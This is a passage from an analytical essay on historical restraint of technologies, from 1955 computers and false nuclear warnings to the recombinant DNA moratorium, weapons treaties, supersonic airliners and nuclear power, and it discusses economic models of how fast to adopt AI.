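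More time could have helped some of these people. If a tenth of an office's clerks leave each year and nobody replaces them, the office shrinks by about 40 percent in five years without any dismissals. But this works only if the employer knows the computer is coming and stops hiring. During a halt with no fixed end, most employers would have kept hiring clerks and then dismissed them when the computers arrived.

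Employers usually had time to plan. Frank Lynn, who studied twenty major innovations for the commission, found that after the Second World War it typically took nine years to recognize a discovery's commercial potential and another five to bring a product to market. But employers did not always tell workers what they knew. In December 1963 the car maker Studebaker closed its operations in South Bend, Indiana, with one week's notice to 7,000 people, as Seligman reported in Commentary. A law requiring a year's notice would have helped workers like these more than a halt to computers.

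### False warnings of nuclear attack

On October 5, 1960, a new American radar in Greenland detected the moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty (Wright, *The Moon and Nuclear War*, 2015). *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), an official history by the Institute for Defense Analyses, also covers the incident. Engineers could in principle have predicted the problem on paper, since they knew where the moon would be, but they discovered it after they had turned the radar on.

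Computers caused more false warnings later. On November 9, 1979, test data got into the live missile warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Jimmy Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. On June 3 and 6, 1980, the system again displayed false attacks, and bomber crews went on alert. The causes were a faulty chip and lax test procedures, according to *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony by GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

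Delaying this system might have helped. GAO had told the Air Force about serious problems and recommended that it redesign the system with modern equipment. Officials therefore already had the information they needed to wait, but the Air Force did not take effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of these failures.

A general halt to new computers would have made things worse. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a study of proposals to slow AI, Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of keeping a technology in use from the danger of moving to a more powerful version. A pause removes only the danger of moving to a more powerful version. In 1979 most of the danger came from the computers already in use, and a halt would have kept the Air Force from replacing them.

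Wiener's argument about speed best fitted uses like missile warning, and NORAD did pause one of its warning computers. After the alarm of June 6, it stopped using the faulty computer as its main source of missile warnings, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), a memorandum to Carter. Engineers then worked on the faults they had found, but GAO testified five years later that false reports had not stopped. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had already told Carter that such reports were virtually inevitable and that the country had to rely on "human safeguards".

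### Personal files and insecure software

The harm computers did to privacy is harder to estimate, partly because people often do not know who has read their records. By the early 1970s, the danger was real enough for Sweden to require permits for computer files about people. Swedish legislators could see what the government and companies had already stored, yet they defined these files so broadly that the law later covered almost everyone with a computer. A legislature in 1955 would have had to guess what the files would contain and who would keep them, so it would probably have written a worse law.

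Insecure software raises a similar difficulty. In 1955 a typical computer ran one job at a time and was not connected to any other. Programmers could check that a payroll program added correctly, but they had no network on which to study how strangers might break in. A five-year halt would have ended long before most owners had to worry about such break-ins.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

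Learning by waiting means studying a technology's effects over time without expanding its use. If Congress had frozen the number of computers in 1955, researchers could still have followed the clerks in offices that already had one. Learning by doing means finding out by building or using more of the technology. For example, nobody could discover how thousands of computers affected a country's records until thousands were in use.

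The case for slowing down depends heavily on which kind of learning matters more. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn only by waiting. Each industry in their model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may be harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster will reveal this at an unknown date, and some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the new technology is safe.

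In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful at the start, and if it is harmful, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. After five years without any sign of harm, the chance falls to about 16 percent, and after twenty to about 8 percent. Because the chance falls slowly, the best policy takes about 40 years to let every industry adopt the technology.

If the technology improves faster, the best policy takes almost 60 years. This follows from the assumption that a more powerful technology does more damage. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of the total.

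Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the disaster comes no sooner when more industries use the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread, though they acknowledge that early adoption might also teach people something. The assumption fits a toxic chemical that researchers can test on animals, but it fits office computers badly because the danger to privacy grew as more organizations kept files that they could combine.

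In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans replied with a model in which people learn by doing, which he contrasts with "lab learning". A laboratory can test a product directly, but it cannot show how people will change their behavior once everyone has the product. If a harm can be discovered only through wide use, delaying adoption also delays its discovery.

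Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 each year but has a 15 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 10. In the first year people should expect to lose 0.5, since 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5. But suppose a year of full use shows whether the technology is harmful. There is an 85 percent chance that it is safe and they can keep using it, so the expected gain in the second year is 0.85. Over the two years they expect to gain 0.35, so they should try it despite the expected loss in the first year.

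That result depends on people being able to abandon the technology. If they cannot, there is a 15 percent chance that they also suffer a net loss of 9 in the second year, which lowers the expected value by 1.35, from a gain of 0.35 to a loss of 1. Gans therefore finds that learning by doing favors faster adoption when people can reverse it, but may favor caution when they cannot.

In 1955, businesses could still have given up their computers fairly easily. Most rented them from IBM, which could take them back, and many still had clerks who knew how to use tabulators. So Gans's argument for trying the technology was strong at first but weakened as banks and airlines came to depend on computers, much as Collingridge's dilemma describes.

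A small trial can show an organization something about a technology without committing it to full adoption. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, compares deploying a new system, running a pilot and waiting. A company that runs a pilot learns at limited cost how the technology fits its own work, and can still abandon it. If the company only waits, it can see how the technology improves elsewhere but learns nothing about its own organization. A government could have done something similar to a pilot in the 1950s by letting a few hundred offices use computers and studying those offices closely.

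### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, combines the two kinds of learning. A regulator oversees a company that decides in each period how far to expand a technology. Nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad for society. People can learn more as the company expands it and as time passes, and some side effects may appear only after long, widespread use. The company can never reduce the technology's scale.

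The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it wants to take more risk than society would. It may not pay for all the harm it causes, or it may receive an unusually large share of the gains if things go well. The regulator does not know exactly what the company will learn or how much risk the company wants to take, so the regulator looks for a rule that does as well as possible in the worst case. The rule could be a tax, a cap or both.

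An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company may expand the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose, given what it has learned so far, if it ran the technology itself. The company pays no tax below the cap and may not go above it. For computers, a regulator might have allowed 500 office machines in 1955 and let the number double each year unless inspectors found serious harm. If they found it, the limit would have stayed the same until they knew more.

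The first theorem is that no other rule guarantees society a better result, whatever the company learns and however much extra risk it wants to take. The main difficulty in the proof is a company that goes more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps because it expects to learn something useful by waiting. Since society is more cautious than the company, a delay that suits the company also suits society, so the regulator does not need to make the company go faster.

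The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep the rule it announces. Suppose it announces a complicated tax in 1955 but by 1958 would prefer a different one. A company that expects this may change its behavior to influence the new rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules that give the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is one the regulator would never later want to replace. This theorem also assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

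A regulator cannot work out from the theorems how fast is too fast, because that depends on how likely and how bad the harm is. The model also has only one company, no foreign rival to take its customers, and a regulator who can measure the technology and enforce the cap. Those assumptions fit IBM in 1955 better than the computer industry of 1970. The assumption that nobody can reverse an expansion fits 1970 better, so no single year matches the whole model.

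Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their model to cases where time lets people make a harmful technology safe, perhaps by passing laws or developing safeguards. Delay is more valuable in these cases, as long as somebody does that work. Gan studies how much safety an AI company could gain from such a delay. In Gan's model, a government promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and to delay development by no more than a year.

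In the main scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, the research takes at least 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the promised maximum is 30 months. If safety research were half as productive as expected, it would need more than 34 months, and the government could not keep both promises. These numbers come from forecasters' judgments, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

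### What a five-year wait is worth

A simpler calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a technology is harmful with probability 0.1, and the harm equals 100 years of its benefits. Waiting five years means losing five years of benefits if the technology is safe, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years of benefits.

If waiting reveals the harm half the time, the chance of avoiding it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. That saves an expected 0.05 × 100 = 5 years of benefits, so waiting is worthwhile. If waiting reveals the harm only one time in ten, it saves 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 year, which is not enough. The gain from waiting equals the loss when waiting reveals the harm 45 percent of the time. That is a high threshold, and it rises if the delay keeps reducing benefits after it ends.

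People need to learn less from a shorter delay for it to be worthwhile. Waiting one year gives up 0.9 years of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it reveals the harm more than 9 percent of the time. This favors brief pauses to answer a definite question.

A cap can also do better than a complete halt. Suppose the government limits the technology to a tenth of its full scale for five years. People keep a tenth of the benefits, so the average loss falls from 4.5 years of benefits to 4.05. If the technology is harmful, they suffer a tenth of the harm during the trial, but suppose the trial reveals the problem 60 percent of the time. They then avoid the remaining 90 years' worth of harm, which saves 0.1 × 0.6 × 90 = 5.4 years on average. That is more than the 4.05 years lost, so the cap is worthwhile, even though a complete halt that revealed the harm one time in ten would not be.

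### What people could have studied in 1955

Computers in 1955 were much closer to the case where waiting reveals the harm one time in ten. During a halt, researchers could have answered some questions about jobs by interviewing clerks at the Census Bureau and in the first businesses with computers, to see who moved to other work and who left. They could also have tested training courses and run payrolls on computers and tabulators side by side to compare the errors. Most of this would have taken a year or two, and none of it required other offices to go without computers.

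A halt would also have produced, by accident, some evidence about whether computers caused unemployment. If computer deliveries had stopped from 1955 to 1960, unemployment would probably have risen anyway, because demand was weak. It actually rose from 4.4 percent in 1955 to 6.8 percent in 1958. A similar rise without new computers would have suggested that computers were not the main cause. But supporters of the halt could have blamed other kinds of automation, and officials still would not have known what effect tens of thousands of computers would have.

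During a delay, researchers could have learned much less about the dangers that did appear, because they had no national databases to examine, no computer networks to defend and no long-range missiles to detect. Some of their guesses about these might have been good, but even an expert could expect the wrong dangers. Von Neumann, who knew as much about computers as anyone, used part of his 1955 essay to warn about controlling the weather.

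The possible harm from most office computers was also far smaller than in the example. If it had equaled ten years of benefits, even a five-year wait that always revealed the problem would have saved the equivalent of at most one year of benefits, while giving up 4.5 years. A general halt in 1955 would therefore probably have been a mistake, although unions had good reason to ask for notice, training and compensation.

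Nuclear warning systems were different because a single mistake could have been catastrophic. Even a small chance of finding a fault justified waiting months before officers relied on a new system. But engineers needed to run the new system during those months, while officers acted only on the old one's alarms. The moon comes back into view every month, so a trial of that length would probably have exposed the problem in Greenland.

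## Restraint on dangerous research and weapons

Most computers in 1955 were too harmless to justify a general halt. Scientists and governments have also tried to restrict more dangerous work, such as engineering microbes, editing human embryos, and building nuclear and biological weapons. Some of these restraints have lasted for decades.

### How researchers collect cases of restraint

Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog lists more than a dozen technologies that people delayed or gave up. One is a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Another is the flying shuttle, a simple device that sped up weaving but did not appear until 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. The shuttle is not a case of restraint in the sense used here, because nobody chose to do without it; inventors apparently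 hadn't thought of it.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, distinguishes technologies that nobody wants, such as a machine that spreads caviar on roads, from valuable ones that people hold back on. She lists technologies that she guesses would be worth a lot of money, but that people pursue much more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. These include many kinds of medical research, human cloning and genetically modified food. She also lists nuclear and biological weapons, but adds that they may simply not be useful. She concludes that deliberately slowing a technology is common.

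Maas thinks his list may be too short, partly because people often assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. A list can also make restraint look easier than it is if it includes technologies that nobody was tempted to pursue. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to screen these out by including a case only if somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others.

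Even this test is hard to apply. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from an earlier vaccine, so they may not have been very tempted to run them.

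A list of successes also cannot show how often restraint works. That would require a list of every serious attempt, including the failures.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Maas's list includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from the early seventeenth century to 1867. If the story were true, it would be one of the best examples of restraint, because Japanese armies had used guns in large numbers and knew how well they worked. The story comes mainly from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free.

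Japanese historians have rejected the claim that Japan gave up guns since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects their evidence, much of it from local records. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, after the country had supposedly given them up. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. On one mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

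Japan's rulers did restrict weapons. In 1588 the warlord who had unified the country ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. In practice his officials cared mostly about swords, because wearing them marked a man as a warrior. The Tokugawa later controlled where gunsmiths could work, and production of new guns had fallen steeply by 1700. But villagers kept their old guns and used them against boars and deer, and each village decided who could be trusted with one.

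People rarely shot each other. Enomoto attributes this to severe punishments and an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not fire on one another. Japan was also at peace, so no lord had to buy guns to keep up with a rival army. Howell (2009) writes in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that people saw guns mainly as farm tools until the 1840s, when they began to fear masterless warriors and other outsiders and to see guns as weapons again.

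Japan therefore limited how people used guns, and the limit held while few people had a reason to break it. That was an achievement, but we can learn little from it about whether a country can give up a weapon that its rivals keep.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could turn human cells cancerous in a laboratory dish. Microbiologists urged Berg to cancel the experiment, and he did in early 1972 (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). But the techniques were improving quickly. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had given *E. coli* a gene that made it resistant to an antibiotic.

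In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Scientists could still put other animal DNA into bacteria, but the signers asked them not to do so lightly. The signers admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

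Several of the signers were doing this research themselves, so the moratorium they asked for would also restrict their own work. They had no inspectors and no power to enforce it. Berg and Singer (1995) nevertheless report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that it was "universally observed". Berg and Maxine Singer had led the effort and could hardly have known what happened in secret laboratories, but their claim is plausible for university scientists. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the results, and publishing them would have revealed the breach.

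The following February, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke while they worked. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. Participants also wanted to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. But they ruled out a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes. The moratorium had lasted seven months for most of the work it covered.

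The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were not law and at first covered only research that the NIH paid for, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH funded the vast majority of these projects and could withdraw the money, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains.

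Members of Congress wanted to go further. Their bills in 1977 and 1978 ranged from licenses for laboratories to a complete moratorium pending a risk assessment. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), but several states and local governments passed their own rules. Meanwhile, the NIH was already loosening its guidelines.

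| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | A new procedure makes the guidelines easier to revise |
| January 1980 | Weaker precautions for many experiments with K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies |
| November 1980 | Weaker precautions for experiments with other types of cell |
| July 1981 | Experiments with K-12 become exempt |
| April 1982 | A simpler version appears, still mandatory for institutions with NIH money |

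The 1978 revision of the guidelines took so long that someone celebrated it with a fake Vatican telegram telling the health secretary, "Habemus regimen recombinatum," as the NIH's director recalled (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The new version suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

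At an earlier meeting at Asilomar in 1973, Francis Black of Yale University warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as saying that scientists ought to "accept some risk". The delay was short, and useful products took longer than expected anyway because the experiments were harder than scientists had thought.

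The feared dangers did not appear either. By 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments without a known accident, and high school students were doing some of them. So the moratorium probably prevented no disaster. Berg and Singer think its benefit was political, because scientists avoided a restrictive national law by acting responsibly. A law might well have been harder to relax than the guidelines, though nobody knows whether Congress would have passed one.

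Scientists learned little about the hazards during the seven months and much more from years of experiments under the guidelines. Those guidelines resembled Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit more than a halt.

### Human cloning and gene editing

After Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many governments banned human cloning. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005.

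Heritable gene editing raises similar objections. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child passes the change on to later generations. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought nobody should consider this without clear medical benefits and complete safety. When a technique called CRISPR later made editing much easier, scientists responded much as they had in 1974, with informal discussions, a published call for a ban on some uses and then a conference, as *Trust in Science* describes.

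This time a scientist ignored them. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. The authorities acted only after the news became public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such work a specific crime. The rules in place in 2018 had not prevented the births, but scientists around the world condemned his work, and his example did not start a race to do the same.

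As of 2026, no worldwide treaty bans heritable editing. The restraint depends on national laws and on the disapproval of other scientists. Grace finds it notable that so many countries have held back without a formal agreement, since she thinks editing could make a country more competitive. But the temptation is weaker than that suggests, because a government would have to wait twenty years or more for edited children to grow up and start work. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can also have their embryos screened instead. The restraint mainly harms the few couples who cannot, and any children whom a safe version of the technique would have spared a disease.

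### Nuclear weapons

Scientists tried to restrain nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. After the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, the physicist Leo Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their results secret so that Germany could not use them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites an earlier study by Grace that found Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous at best. Secrecy later failed in the American bomb program because Soviet spies infiltrated it.

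In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international organization would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz gives several reasons why support for the plan collapsed, including the growing hostility between the two countries and their unwillingness to give up sovereignty. Soviet leaders also saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Their concern had some basis, because American scientists would have kept their knowledge of how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they acquired it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

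Governments later had more success with a smaller goal, limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. As of 2026, nine countries have them. Maas reports that governments ran or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

The main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any and agreed to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Inspectors can do this because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialized equipment that is usually large and expensive.

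The treaty does not account for the whole gap between Kennedy's forecast and the actual number. He was describing a danger, and he may have overestimated it. Some countries felt safe under American protection, and others decided that a bomb would cost too much. The treaty also had the least effect on the governments that most wanted the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty also did not stop the two superpowers from building thousands more warheads in the 1970s and 1980s.

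Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation of why this treaty succeeded when the Baruch Plan had failed. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and both gained if nobody else joined them. Boudreaux's study also argues that rivals will not accept a plan that makes one country's lead permanent. The Soviet Union would not in 1946, but most countries have put up with the 1970 treaty, which is also openly unequal. The difference was that the limit now favored both of the countries best able to enforce it. The other members accept inspections and a permanent disadvantage.

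### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The United States had already ended its offensive biological weapons program in 1969. The convention's members promised not to develop, make or stockpile such weapons, but the convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

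The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons program. Thousands of people worked on it, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the program had existed.

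Soviet scientists tried to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the experiments Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to put off. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on biological weapons to its guidelines. Johnson reports that the committee voted against it because the Biological Weapons Convention already covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. The committee was right about the law, but the Soviet Union was violating the convention.

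The United States gave up little by keeping the promise. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its military doubted how useful germs would be in a war. The danger was that the Soviet Union might gain a weapon that Americans had no defense against. The convention still had some value. It gave smaller countries a reason not to start programs of their own, and Soviet officials had to hide work that they could otherwise have done openly.

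### Why some restraints lasted

Restraint lasted longest when the people who held back gave up little. University biologists lost a few months, and governments that banned human cloning lost nothing they needed. By contrast, Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons enough that they broke a treaty to have them, and Pakistan built a nuclear bomb to match India's despite pressure from the United States. The long lists of abandoned technologies are therefore less encouraging, since many of those who abandoned them probably gave up little.

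A chokepoint matters most when somebody with money and power wants to cheat. The NIH controlled most of the money for recombinant DNA research, and nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium. Biological weapons have no equivalent, because a factory can use similar tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Heritable gene editing has no strong chokepoint either, yet only one researcher is widely known to have broken the restraint. A chokepoint also matters more when a single violation can do great harm. One undetected weapons program could kill a great many people, while the restraint on gene editing could survive the birth of a few edited children.

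Scientists have unusual influence while a field is small. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, might be worth more than a trillion dollars a year, but climate scientists long treated research on it as taboo. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts. He Jiankui lacked the editor's standing, and other scientists rejected his work. Disapproval had even less effect on Soviet weapons scientists, who worked in secret for a government that wanted their results.

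A restraint is also more likely to be worthwhile if somebody has a reason to relax it. The NIH wanted recombinant DNA research to succeed, so it reviewed its guidelines often and removed those it no longer thought necessary. Many regulators have the opposite incentive, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom credit them for approving something useful. Grace's example is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Nobody knows whether trials in those years would have produced a vaccine, or how many deaths it would have prevented.

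## Restraint on commercial technologies, and what follows when it ends

Computers had thousands of buyers, whereas biological weapons and edited embryos had few, so restrictions on computers are closer to restrictions on other products that companies hoped to sell widely. Since 1970, governments have held back supersonic airliners, nuclear power stations and genetically modified crops. Some of those restrictions are now ending, so these cases also provide evidence on whether a technology advances rapidly once people are free to build it again.

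### Supersonic airliners

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France had already agreed to build one, Concorde, and Pan American had taken options on six. Officials seem to have realized that such planes were premature but saw no way to escape the competition, according to Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *The Supersonic Transport* (1974).

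Kennedy told Congress that the government could redirect or end the supersonic airliner project if engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the plane could not make money, or if its sonic booms disturbed the public too much. An aircraft trails a shock wave the whole time it flies faster than sound, and people on the ground in a strip tens of miles wide hear it as a loud crack.

By 1969 all of these dangers had come true. Boeing had given up on movable wings because the machinery was too heavy, and the planned aircraft had grown from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, which would make its boom stronger. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. Those booms raised the air pressure by an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot, and the SST would now produce about 2 while cruising. More than 15,000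 people complained, and only 73 percent of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms.

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the SST, and both were unfavorable. He continued the project anyway because he wanted the United States to keep its lead in aviation. Kennedy's conditions did not stop the SST because nobody was required to act when they were met.

Congress stopped the supersonic transport (SST) by refusing to fund it. In March 1971 the House voted against it 215 to 204, and the Senate followed 51 to 46, The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported. That May the Senate voted 58 to 37 to remove another $85.3 million for the SST from a spending bill, according to Voteview's roll-call record. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the project. Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers, according to HistoryLink.

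In 1973 the FAA also banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to prevent sonic booms. It restricted speed instead because researchers could not say how much boom was acceptable, and nobody could monitor or control booms well enough to enforce a limit.

The United States lost little at first. Air France and British Airways took only seven Concordes each. The plane burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747, and Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* gives round-trip fares of $12,000 or more. An American SST would have been larger and faster but would have faced the same problems. The restriction also spared people under busy air routes daily booms stronger than those in Oklahoma City. It was feasible and, in the 1970s, almost certainly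 beneficial.

The ban on supersonic flight over land became harder to defend as aircraft and instruments improved. Because it limited speed regardless of noise, manufacturers had no incentive to build a quieter supersonic plane, which they still could not sell for overland flights. The FAA asked for information about future supersonic designs in 1986 and proposed noise rules for their takeoffs and landings in 1990, but withdrew the proposal in 1994. The ban stayed in place throughout.

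In early 2025 an American company, Boom Supersonic, flew a test jet faster than sound without a disruptive boom on the ground, according to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate*. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. In 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would let an airliner fly at any speed if its boom raised air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twelfth of the average boom in Oklahoma City. The public comment period closed on August 17, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026), and Trump's order gives the FAA until June 6, 2027 to finish its noise standards. The House passed a bill with the same purpose on March 24, 2026, according to the office of Representative Troy Nehls, and a Senate committee approved a similar one that July.

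The proposed rule targets the harm directly. The FAA could not have enforced it in 1973, but it probably could have enforced it many years before 2026.

### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered about 250 power reactors between the 1950s and the late 1970s. They cancelled nearly half, including every one they ordered after 1973. Building reactors had become very slow and expensive, though no national law forbade new ones.

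In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the political scientist Roger Pielke blames the high costs and long construction times of American nuclear plants mainly on the government repeatedly changing safety rules while plants were being built. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The median plant that was under construction at the time and finished later cost 2.8 times as much as the median earlier plant and took 2.2 times as long to build. The American Enterprise Institute's copy of the essay compares 91 American reactors with 66 French ones. American costs peaked at nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and construction times reached 13 to 17 years, while French costs rose less.

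The 2.8 figure probably overstates the effect of the accident. Badly managed plants that were already years behind schedule were more likely to be unfinished in March 1979, so the plants subject to the new rules would have included many expensive ones anyway. Costs had also begun to rise much earlier. They went up by 15 to 20 percent between March 1967 and March 1968, according to a government report cited in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*. Wages and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points of that, and some of the increases affected coal and oil plants too.

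Pielke took his figures from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016). Earlier studies covered the United States and France almost exclusively and left out about three-quarters of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. Lovering and colleagues added other countries and found that costs had risen less in most of them and had fallen in South Korea. If so, high reactor costs result from national conditions rather than from the technology itself.

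Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, and ignored problems with the French data. If a utility spends evenly over construction and borrows at 8 percent, interest adds about 22 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 88 percent to one that takes fifteen. Overnight costs therefore understate how much delay cost American utilities. They are still useful for Pielke's purpose, because a rise in overnight cost must come from extra work, materials or wages.

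*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used fifty years of American data to try to separate the causes of rising nuclear construction costs. Indirect expenses, such as engineering services and supervision, accounted for more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987. Later plants of a given design also cost more than the first, although costs normally fall as builders gain experience. Safety rules explain only part of the excess, according to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* But stricter rules can also require more engineers and supervisors, so regulation can raise indirect costs too.

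The dispute has produced unusual alliances. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* complains that many progressive supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation raised its costs much, while opponents of nuclear power insist that it did. Some rules had good reasons behind them. The Cato Institute generally opposes regulation, but its *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* gives the example of a 1975 fire that burned through a room full of cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

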